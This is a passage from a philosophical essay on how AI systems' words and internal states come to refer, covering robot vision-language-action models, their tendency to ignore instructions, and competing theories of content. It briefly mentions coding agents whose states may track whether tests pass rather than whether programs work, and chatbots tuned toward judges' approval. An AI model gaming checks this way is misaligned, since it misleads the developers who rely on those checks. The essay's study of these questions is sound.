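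As with the Minecraft agents, practice changed only a model's notes and code, so on a selection-based theory it can't have added much to what a word like "kettle" refers to. But the success shows that the model can apply its words to objects it sees through a camera, which is much closer to what Harnad asked for than talking about kettles is.

How well a model follows instructions through a robot depends on what it controls. In Anthropic's robotics tests, language models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pre-trained controller. A model that uses a word well in text may also fail to apply it well in a room. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios, first as written descriptions and then with the model controlling a simulated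 robot. The models behaved well in nearly all the written versions. With the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and the smaller model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so this is not an estimate of how often it would happen in a home.

For Harnad, such failures are evidence that the words involved are not directly grounded. They are weaker evidence that the words fail to refer, because people can refer to things they misidentify. The patient who believed that arthritis had spread to their thigh, for example, was still referring to arthritis.

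### Movements as tokens

In SayCan, no training signal from the robot reaches the network that handles the words. A vision-language-action model (VLA) removes this separation because developers take a model already trained on images and text and train it further to produce a robot's movements.

Training on images alone may not do much to connect a system's words to the world. The model CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gives its internal states a function involving the things in the pictures, since success depends only on correct pairing. They expect more from training on movement, because it ties the states to what happens when a robot acts.

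RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, represents each movement as a string of eight tokens. One token marks whether to stop, three describe how far the hand should move in each direction, three describe how far it should turn, and one describes how far the gripper should open. RT-2 divides the range of each of the last seven quantities into 256 equal intervals and represents each interval with a token. If the hand could move up to 10 cm either way along an axis, for example, each interval would cover about 0.8 mm, and a movement of 3 cm in the positive direction would fall in interval 166 (counting from 0).

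Because movements are now tokens, developers can train the model on them as they would on text. Given a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the apple", the model learns to predict the movement tokens in a recorded demonstration. The same parameters process the word "apple" in instructions and in captions. Google DeepMind also kept training RT-2 on images and text from the web so that it wouldn't lose what it had learned from them.

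In unfamiliar conditions, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1, an earlier model without RT-2's web training. RT-2 could also pick out a rock as an improvised hammer or an energy drink for someone tired, although the robot demonstrations hadn't taught it to do this. Much of its ability with words evidently came from the web.

Tokens are slow to produce one by one and too coarse for delicate work. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, therefore gave its model π0 (2024) an extra network called an action expert. The action expert uses the vision-language model's internal states to produce about a second of movement at once. It starts from random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them until they describe a smooth movement.

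With this design, training on movement could again bypass the language model. An untrained action expert sends poor training signals back into the language model and can damage what it has learned. In 2025, Physical Intelligence blocked these signals and trained the language model to predict movement tokens instead, while the action expert learned the smooth movements. Because of the token training, movement still shapes the language model's states. Without it, training on movement would have had no effect on the language model, as with PaLM in SayCan.

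Google DeepMind combines both arrangements. It described a robot model that reasons before it acts and shows its reasoning (Google DeepMind, 2025). In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes a later system in which a reasoning model talks to people, plans the steps and tracks progress, while a separate VLA moves the robot. In one demonstration, someone told a humanoid to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". It walked to a table, picked up the watering can, carried it to the shelves and put it in the bin.

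*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the next version in November. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Depending on the type of task, its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than an earlier model's. On Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid picked metal brackets out of loose bins and sorted them in the order the line needed, with 96% success, though the company didn't disclose the number of trials. These are impressive results for handling objects, but a robot could repeatedly tie bows or sort brackets without being given a different instruction.

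### Copying a movement and succeeding at a task

Most robots that follow instructions learn by imitation. A person remotely operates the robot through a task hundreds of times, and developers train a model on the recordings, as a roboticist explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Physical Intelligence's robots learned to insert keys and spread peanut butter this way, using cameras but no sense of force.

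Imitation training scores a model on how closely it matches what a person did. If the robot's hand drifts a centimetre from the recorded path, the penalty is the same whether the robot would still have caught the cup or knocked it over. Success affects the training indirectly, because people usually choose to record successful attempts. Imitation therefore selects some of the model's states because they help it match actions that made the world turn out a certain way when a person performed them. Coelho Mollo and Millière write that training a VLA selects some of its states because they help it choose actions that make the world turn out a certain way, which is slightly too strong for imitation.

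A model that learns by copying recordings of a person reaching for a cup can't match the movement across many recordings unless it tracks the cup's position, because the hand goes to wherever the cup is. One of the model's states could therefore acquire the function of carrying this information, even without any reward for success. Butlin would classify such a robot with the network that copies an expert player, as a system with functions but no goals of its own.

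Reinforcement learning makes the robot's own results count. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence described a system called π*0.6 that learned this way after an initial stage of imitation. The method, which the company named Recap, has four steps:

1. The robot attempts a task many times. People label each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
2. A separate network learns to estimate how much time remains until the task is successfully finished, and treats failures as very long delays.
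3. The training program compares these estimates before and after each movement, and labels the movement as good or bad for progress.
4. The VLA trains on all the movements with their labels attached. When the robot goes to work, its input asks for movements labelled good.

Suppose the network predicts that a robot needs 40 more seconds to fold a shirt. The robot makes a movement that takes one second, and the network then predicts 30 more. The predicted total, counting that second, is now 31 seconds instead of 40, so the movement saved 9 seconds and counts as good. If the robot had dropped a sleeve and the new prediction had been 55 seconds, the movement would have added 16 seconds.

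π*0.6 made espresso, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes. On some of the hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour and roughly halved the rate of failure. Here the fate of the shirt does help to explain why the model has the parameters it has, and a teacher's elegant movement earns nothing if the shirt ends up on the floor. People still labelled the outcomes, but a folded shirt is easier to judge than a persuasive essay.

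Neither method guarantees that a robot will use the words it is given. If it receives the instruction "fold the shirt" only when a shirt is in front of it and there is nothing else to do, it can succeed every time without using the instruction.

### When the robot doesn't need the instruction

Researchers have found that many VLAs learn to do almost exactly this. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated household tasks on which VLAs often succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, their positions, the instructions and the surroundings, and success fell from over 90% to zero. Models still made the usual grasping movement when researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant object, and their movements stayed the same when the instruction was gibberish. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that modest changes, for example to the camera angle or the robot's starting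 position, could reduce success from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instruction had little effect, and further tests suggested that this was because the models were ignoring the instruction altogether.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports the same pattern more directly. All the VLAs it tested kept high scores on LIBERO when the researchers removed the instruction. When the researchers gave a new instruction in a familiar scene, the models tended to carry out the task they had practised there, prompted by objects from the practised tasks.

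The models in these tests were trained with instructions and then tested without them. *LangForce* (2026) describes a model trained without any instructions. On 24 simulated tasks for a humanoid at a table, it succeeded 44.6% of the time on average, about three percentage points below the 47.8% for a version trained with instructions.

*APT* (2026) explains mathematically why this happens. Let ε be the most uncertainty that can remain about the instruction once the model has seen the scene. If L is the lowest average penalty a model can reach, then

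L(scene and words) ≤ L(scene only) ≤ L(scene and words) + ε

So ignoring the words can never cost a model more than ε. Suppose that in the recordings of a certain kitchen, the instruction is "put the bowl on the stove" 99% of the time and "put the bowl in the drawer" 1% of the time. The uncertainty is then

−0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.056

If the two instructions were equally common, it would be ln 2, or about 0.69, twelve times as much. *APT* adds that a model that ignores the words is also simpler, so training that starts from a random action expert tends to produce such a model first.

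Some models respond to the words, but in the wrong way. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes tests with a red object and a blue one, one above the other. During training, the word "red" had gone with a downward movement. When the researchers put the red object at the top, the robot's hand could still move down in response to the word. In another case, the robot took the top object whatever colour the instruction named.

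*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes two routes by which an instruction can affect a robot's movement. The words can help the model find the named object in the image, which it then reaches for, or they can trigger a familiar movement directly. A probe that detects a representation of the named object inside the model can't show which route guides the hand, so some researchers block one route at a time and watch what the robot does.

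The distinction also explains why making a robot pay more attention to language can fail. Several methods compare the model's movement with and without the instruction, then exaggerate the difference. This strengthens both routes, so a robot that has learned "red means down" may move down more strongly. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* instead strengthens the first route and weakens the second while the robot chooses its movement.

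### Which states the success selected

To put a bowl on a stove, a robot must have information about where the bowl is, even if it ignores what anyone tells it. Training on physical tasks therefore gives good reason to think that some of a VLA's visual states represent bowls, or at least things with a bowl's shape and position. It gives much weaker reason to think that training selected a state connecting the word "bowl" to bowls. In the kitchen where the instruction is almost always the same, such a state would hardly reduce the penalty.

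A system has to use a word to choose its action only if the same scene calls for different actions depending on the word. Many robot recordings don't meet this condition. The agent that learned "red" in simulated rooms had better training in this respect, although it never touched anything real. Its instruction and objects varied at random, and it lost a point for choosing the wrong object. The Talking Heads likewise had to pick one shape out of several on the same whiteboard.

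The robot that moves down on hearing "red" is a harder case. The word contributed to success during training, so the internal state it produces may well have a function. But the robot succeeded because that state sent the hand to the right place, and the colour of the object there played no part. So the state's content is closer to the command "go down" than to anything about red things. When the red object moves to the top and the hand still goes down, the robot fails at the task its developers intended, even though the state does what training selected it to do.

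None of this shows that a VLA's word "red" refers to nothing. As with SIMA 2, the word may have referred to red things before robot training, and neglect of the word during that training doesn't obviously change this. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for this by treating what a VLA inherits from its language model separately from what training on movement adds. The instruction tests are evidence only about what that training adds.

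They also make inheritance look more important. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), a November ranking of robot-control systems, put general language models in the first two places, ahead of every dedicated robot model. In RoboColiseum, an October test reported in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！*, four general models beat the dedicated ones at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a dedicated model at manipulation such as opening doors and pouring. One general model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the researchers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands.

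The advice about handles worked because the model could already connect the word "handle" to the right part of the object in front of it. That ability seems unlikely to have come from training to copy a person's arm movements, although developers don't publish everything that goes into such models. The dedicated robots used words less well, despite having had far more practice at lifting and pouring.

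Better training could change this for VLAs. Some researchers add demonstrations that pair the same scene with different instructions. For example, a robot might face a red bowl and a blue bowl that swap places at random, and hear each colour half the time. It would pick the right bowl only half the time if it ignored the words or always moved down when it heard "red", but it could succeed every time by using the word to find the bowl. Success would then favour a state that links the word to the colour, whether the robot learned from demonstrations or from its own results.

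The method in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* could then help to check what training had produced. It works while the robot is acting and doesn't change the parameters, so it can't give a state a new function. If strengthening the route through the image sends the hand to the named bowl, the model must already have had a state that connected the name to the bowl. Running the same check before and after robot training would show whether the work with real bowls had strengthened that connection, weakened it or left it unchanged.

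## Whose standard of success fixes the content

The systems described so far learned from very different kinds of success, and in some systems success barely affected the states that process words.

| System | What counted as success | What judged it | Did this change the states that handle words? | Contents it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHRDLU | Carrying out the user's command | Winograd, while writing the program | No, Winograd wrote them by hand | Simulated blocks, if a designer can give a state its function |
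| The 2017 agent in simulated rooms | Choosing the object that fits the instruction | The simulation | Yes, together with a word-prediction task | Properties of simulated objects |
| The Talking Heads | Finding the object the speaker had chosen | The speaker | Yes | Positions, colours and sizes on a whiteboard |
| Networks with invented codes for pictures | Choosing the target picture | An automatic check | Yes | Any reliable difference between the pictures |
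| Language models after pre-training only | Predicting the next token | The text | Yes | Patterns in text, or some of what the text describes |
| Chatbots after preference tuning | Writing the response that judges prefer | People, often through a reward model | Partly, since many of these states already existed | The facts, the judges' beliefs or the judges' approval |
| Coding agents | Passing tests and other checks | Mostly programs | Probably | Files and programs, or only whether a check will pass |
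| SayCan | Completing a physical skill | The result of each attempt | Yes in the value function, no in PaLM | Objects in the kitchen, for the value function |
| Vision-language-action models | Matching a recorded movement, or finishing a task | The recording, or people who label results | Often very little | Positions and shapes of objects, or a familiar movement |

Robots' success depends most directly on the physical world, but many robots can succeed without using their instructions. Language models need words for everything they do, but the standards of success that shape them mostly depend on text and people's judgements. The Talking Heads and the 2017 agent avoided both problems, though only in very small worlds. Coding agents come closest to combining real consequences with a large vocabulary, at least for words about files and programs.

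Several of the contents in the table are still competing possibilities. If a coding agent's internal state marks a program as good, and the program passes its tests but doesn't work, the state is wrong by the developers' standard but right by the training's standard.

### The standard that training applied

Coelho Mollo and Millière determine what a state represents by the standard of success that shaped it. If training kept a state because it predicted passed tests, the state represents passed tests, whatever the developers hoped for. This standard also helps explain why the state exists, and, as Butlin argued, putting the model to a new use doesn't change the standard.

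In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a theory of content for neural networks should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, identify which internal states have content, and help predict what happens when researchers change those states. A system's training history helps more to explain error than to predict the effects of these changes, since changing a state has the same effect whatever the state's history.

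Wojciech Kryszak, a reader who commented on the post, asked how a language model differs from a PID controller, a simple device that can hold a car at a steady speed. An engineer adjusts the controller until it works well, so its internal states were also shaped by successful behaviour. In both cases, a person judges the success. Defenders of the training-history view could accept that the controller represents the car's speed, because they don't claim that representation requires a mind. But if people's purposes guide the training, perhaps those purposes fix the content directly.

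### Functions from deployment

Philosophers disagree about what gives an artefact its function. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists four candidates: the intentions of its designers, the practices and goals of its users, its causal role in a larger system (such as a spam filter's role in managing email), and its history of selection and use.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper from the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), argues that people's purposes set the standard of success. An AI system has what the paper calls a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if its developers trained it only to predict the next token.

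This account is harder to extend to the states inside the chatbot. Winograd knew what each of SHRDLU's stored facts was for, but nobody designs the individual states of a neural network. Hurshman argued in 2024 that the parts of such opaque networks have no functions derived from people's intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work.

The ESPP paper answers with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the plates helped it do so. The paper concludes that forming the plates was the minerals' function. Similarly, a part of a network has the function of doing something if doing it helps the whole system fulfil its deployment function, even if no engineer knows that the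 part exists.

The example doesn't clearly favour purposes over history. If Roman builders kept using the recipe because their harbour walls lasted, the recipe also survived through a kind of selection. The first batch would be a better test, because its minerals had no record of success. They already had their function on the deployment account, but not on a selection-based one.

The paper sets three requirements for an account of function in AI systems:

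- It must make sense of malfunction. A part that fails to make its usual contribution should count as failing, and not merely as doing something different.
- It must allow misrepresentation. A state whose function is to carry information about something should be wrong when it fails to do so.
- It must suit the explanations that researchers want. People who study the inside of AI models usually want to predict and fix failures at the tasks the models now perform.

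The paper accepts that training history can meet the first two requirements, but argues that only deployment functions meet the third. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also appeals to purposes, arguing that ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false because its programmers designed it to give true answers to people's questions.

The deployment account says a part has a function because it contributes to the system's task, so it still has to explain how a part that fails to contribute keeps its function. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, raises a related problem for theories of animal minds that don't appeal to history. Timothy Schroeder, for example, bases functions on self-regulation, so that a visual state represents prey if the animal's visual system would correct the state when there was no prey. A blindfold prevents this correction, but a blindfolded animal's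 visual states don't lose their content. Schroeder could say that only normal conditions count, but Hundertmark argues that what is normal for an animal depends on how selection designed it, so this reply would rely on history.

Hundertmark's argument doesn't concern AI, and defenders of deployment functions have a reply that Schroeder lacks, because an artefact has actual designers and users. These designers and users may know nothing about a particular state inside a chatbot, but they know the conditions in which the chatbot should work, such as receiving a complete question. A state could keep its function during a failure because it contributes under those conditions. Content would then depend partly on designers' past decisions, though not on the training.

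### Something at stake for the system

Developers choose the reward and users choose the task, so on both accounts the standard of success comes from people. Enactivists, who explain minds through what living things do to keep themselves going, think a system with a mind must have its own standards.

Ezequiel Di Paolo developed this idea in a 2005 paper on adaptivity. A living cell must keep rebuilding itself or it falls apart, so some conditions help it to continue and others threaten it, regardless of what an observer thinks. But survival alone distinguishes only between living and dying. Di Paolo added that an organism must be able to detect when it is nearing the limits of what it can survive, and change course in time. For a bacterium that can do this, conditions can be better or worse while it is still alive.

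In *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009), Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke argued that giving a machine a body does not meet this requirement, because the designers still supply its goals. They proposed that an AI system would have to produce and maintain its own identity, and regulate its interactions with its surroundings according to what it needs to continue. A warehouse robot that recharges itself would probably not qualify, because it stays intact when its battery runs out and works again after someone charges it, whereas a cell without energy decays. None of the systems in the table meets the requirement either. A low reward changes a network's parameters, but the network would continue to exist without any reward.

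In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin agree with teleosemantics that evolution can direct a frog's response at flies, but they deny that this gives the frog any internal state that is true or false. They think content that can be true or false arises only with shared practices such as language. Having something at stake would therefore not be enough to produce such content in either frogs or chatbots.

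One reply to the demand that something be at stake is that many accepted functions don't help their bearers survive. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, but the sting still has the function of defending the colony. An enactivist could answer that the sting helps the colony survive. That answer is harder to give for the volunteer in Shea's example, who learned to press the F key to earn points. The rewards gave that habit its function, and nobody's survival depended on it.

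An abstract from the European Congress of Analytic Philosophy (ECAP, 2026) supports this reply with a minimal account of function based on reinforcement. Reproduction and competition can make a function more specific, but they don't make it a different kind of thing. On this account, an internal state that reward has reinforced could have a function even if the system has nothing to lose.

The reply shows that functions don't require survival, but not that the standard of success belongs to the system. Enactivists can agree that a fuel gauge has a function and add that the function matters only to drivers. This is a good reason to deny that the gauge has concerns of its own, but a weaker reason to deny that it represents the fuel level, since a map can represent Paris without having anything at stake.

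A system might also have some standards of its own without being alive. *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an artefact's ways of compensating for disturbances can define what counts as an error. For example, a phone may combine satellite signals with readings from its motion sensors, and reject a signal that suddenly places it in another country. Because these mechanisms together track the phone's location, a false signal counts as an error even if no designer anticipated it. The post notes that evolved artefacts, which have no explicit designer, can work this way too. Enactivists would probably reply that the phone itself still has no need to track its location.

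### One state in a harbour office

Suppose engineers train a small language model only to predict the next word in a port's old weather bulletins. Each bulletin gives the morning's air pressure and wind, followed by a forecast. After training, the harbour office types in each morning's readings and shows captains the model's forecast. A certain state inside the model becomes active just before it writes "gale".

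The forecaster who wrote the old bulletins was cautious and often predicted gales that never came. On 100 mornings when the state is active, the forecaster would have written "gale" on 95, but a gale arrives on only 60. The three answers then give different accounts of the same state:

| What fixes the content | What the state represents | Mistakes on the 100 mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Training history | That the word "gale" comes next | 5 |
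| Deployment | That a gale is coming | 40 |
| The system's own stake | Nothing | None, because it can't be wrong |

The result for training history assumes the argument from pre-training doesn't extend to this case. Tracking an Othello board helped a model predict the transcript, but a state that tracked only real gales would have predicted these bulletins worse. The result for deployment assumes the state helps warn captains by carrying information about gales. The state carries that information if gales are less common when it is inactive.

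The deployment account matches what the harbour office cares about, since 40 false alarms are a serious problem. But they happen because the model learned in training to imitate a cautious forecaster. Researchers would need to know this to fix the model, so the third requirement doesn't favour the deployment account as clearly as the ESPP paper suggests. They could also count the false alarms as failures of the model's forecasts without saying that the state misrepresents the weather.

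A model can also have more than one deployment function. If a novelist uses the same model to write bulletins in the old forecaster's style, the state helps by predicting the forecaster's wording. When the novelist and a captain read the same forecast, the state would seem to have two contents, one wrong for the captain and one right for the novelist. A defender could accept this, as a clock in a play may show the wrong time for the audience but the right time for the story, but then the content would no longer be a fact about the model alone.

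The harbour office could make the two standards agree by training the model further, with a reward that depends on whether a gale arrives. Training would then favour a state that tracks gales, which is also what the captains need. An enactivist would still say that only the captains have anything to lose in a storm.

### Models with notes and tools

Many AI systems now combine a language model with files, a search tool and other programs. As with SayCan, it isn't obvious which part has the content. Suppose someone asks an assistant to plan dinners, and it saves a note that their friend Ana is allergic to peanuts. A month later, the model reads the note and leaves peanuts out of a recipe.

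Nobody trained the model on facts about Ana, and its parameters hold no information about her between conversations. The file does, but it has no effect until the model reads it. If the user deleted the file, the assistant would lose the information about Ana's allergy. If the company replaced the model, the note could still guide the recipes. This suggests that the note has the content, but only as part of a system that writes and reads notes.

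The training-history view can use Millikan's account of honeybee dances to explain how words can be about new things. Evolution selected a general way of producing and using dances, rather than a separate dance for each patch of flowers, so a new dance can be about a newly discovered patch. Similarly, if training rewarded an agent for writing accurate notes and using them later, a new note could be about someone who played no part in the training. A model that received a notebook only after training wouldn't have this history of using notes.

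On the deployment account, the note helps the assistant plan safe dinners by carrying information about Ana, whether or not anyone trained the model to use notes. An enactivist might instead look at a larger system that includes the user and Ana, since Ana is the one the peanuts could harm. The choice of standard therefore affects both what the content is and how much of the system a researcher has to examine to find it.

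### Referential profiles

So far we have treated reference as a connection between a representation and one thing. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that this is too simple, even for people. We can't look into other people's minds to see what their words are connected to, so we judge that someone refers to Paris because they can answer questions about it, accept corrections, and distinguish it from Paris, Texas. A "referential profile" is Rhee's term for the organised set of such abilities, associations and uses.

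People build their profiles partly from perception and memory. A language model has neither, but Rhee argues that it can inherit some of the structure of human profiles from text. Training on next-token prediction helps because it adjusts the scores of all possible next tokens together. For a token with probability *p*, the update raises the score in proportion to 1 − *p* if the token was correct and lowers it in proportion to *p* if it wasn't.

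Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of", and the model gives "France" a probability of 0.7 and "Texas" 0.1. If "France" comes next, training pushes "France" up with a strength of 0.3 and "Texas" down with a strength of 0.1. A text about Paris, Texas, would push the other way. Over many texts, the model learns which continuations fit which context, so "Paris" doesn't need one fixed association.

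As evidence that such profiles exist inside models, Rhee cites a state for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers strengthened it, the model kept mentioning the bridge. The name reaches the model as several tokens, but the state responds to the bridge as a single thing. Rhee also cites Dai and colleagues, who identified neurons that help the older language model BERT express particular facts. A fact such as which city is the capital of France can be worded in many ways, so states like these do more than match a fixed phrase.

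Such experiments show that a state affects what the model writes, but they don't show what the state refers to. A model probably has an equally rich profile for Sherlock Holmes, including his address and his friend, although Holmes never existed. Rhee could reply that human practice distinguishes the two cases, because people have visited Paris and written about it, whereas a novelist invented Holmes. The profile would then explain how a model uses a reference that people have already established.

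Rhee concludes that language models may have derivative reference, which passes through language and takes a numerical form. This differs from a person's reference in kind, not in degree. Reference may not vary with how rich a profile is. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was a physicist can still use the name to refer to him.

Some contents do seem more definite than others. The Talking Heads' word "bozopite" could at first mean either "large" or "wide". A language model's contents might also be definite but unfamiliar. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may track features of the world that don't match human concepts, because their training differs so much from human learning. The state in the harbour model, for example, might track weather that would have worried one cautious forecaster, rather than gales or the word "gale".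 Researchers who labelled it "gale" would then be surprised when it stayed inactive before a storm the forecaster would have missed.
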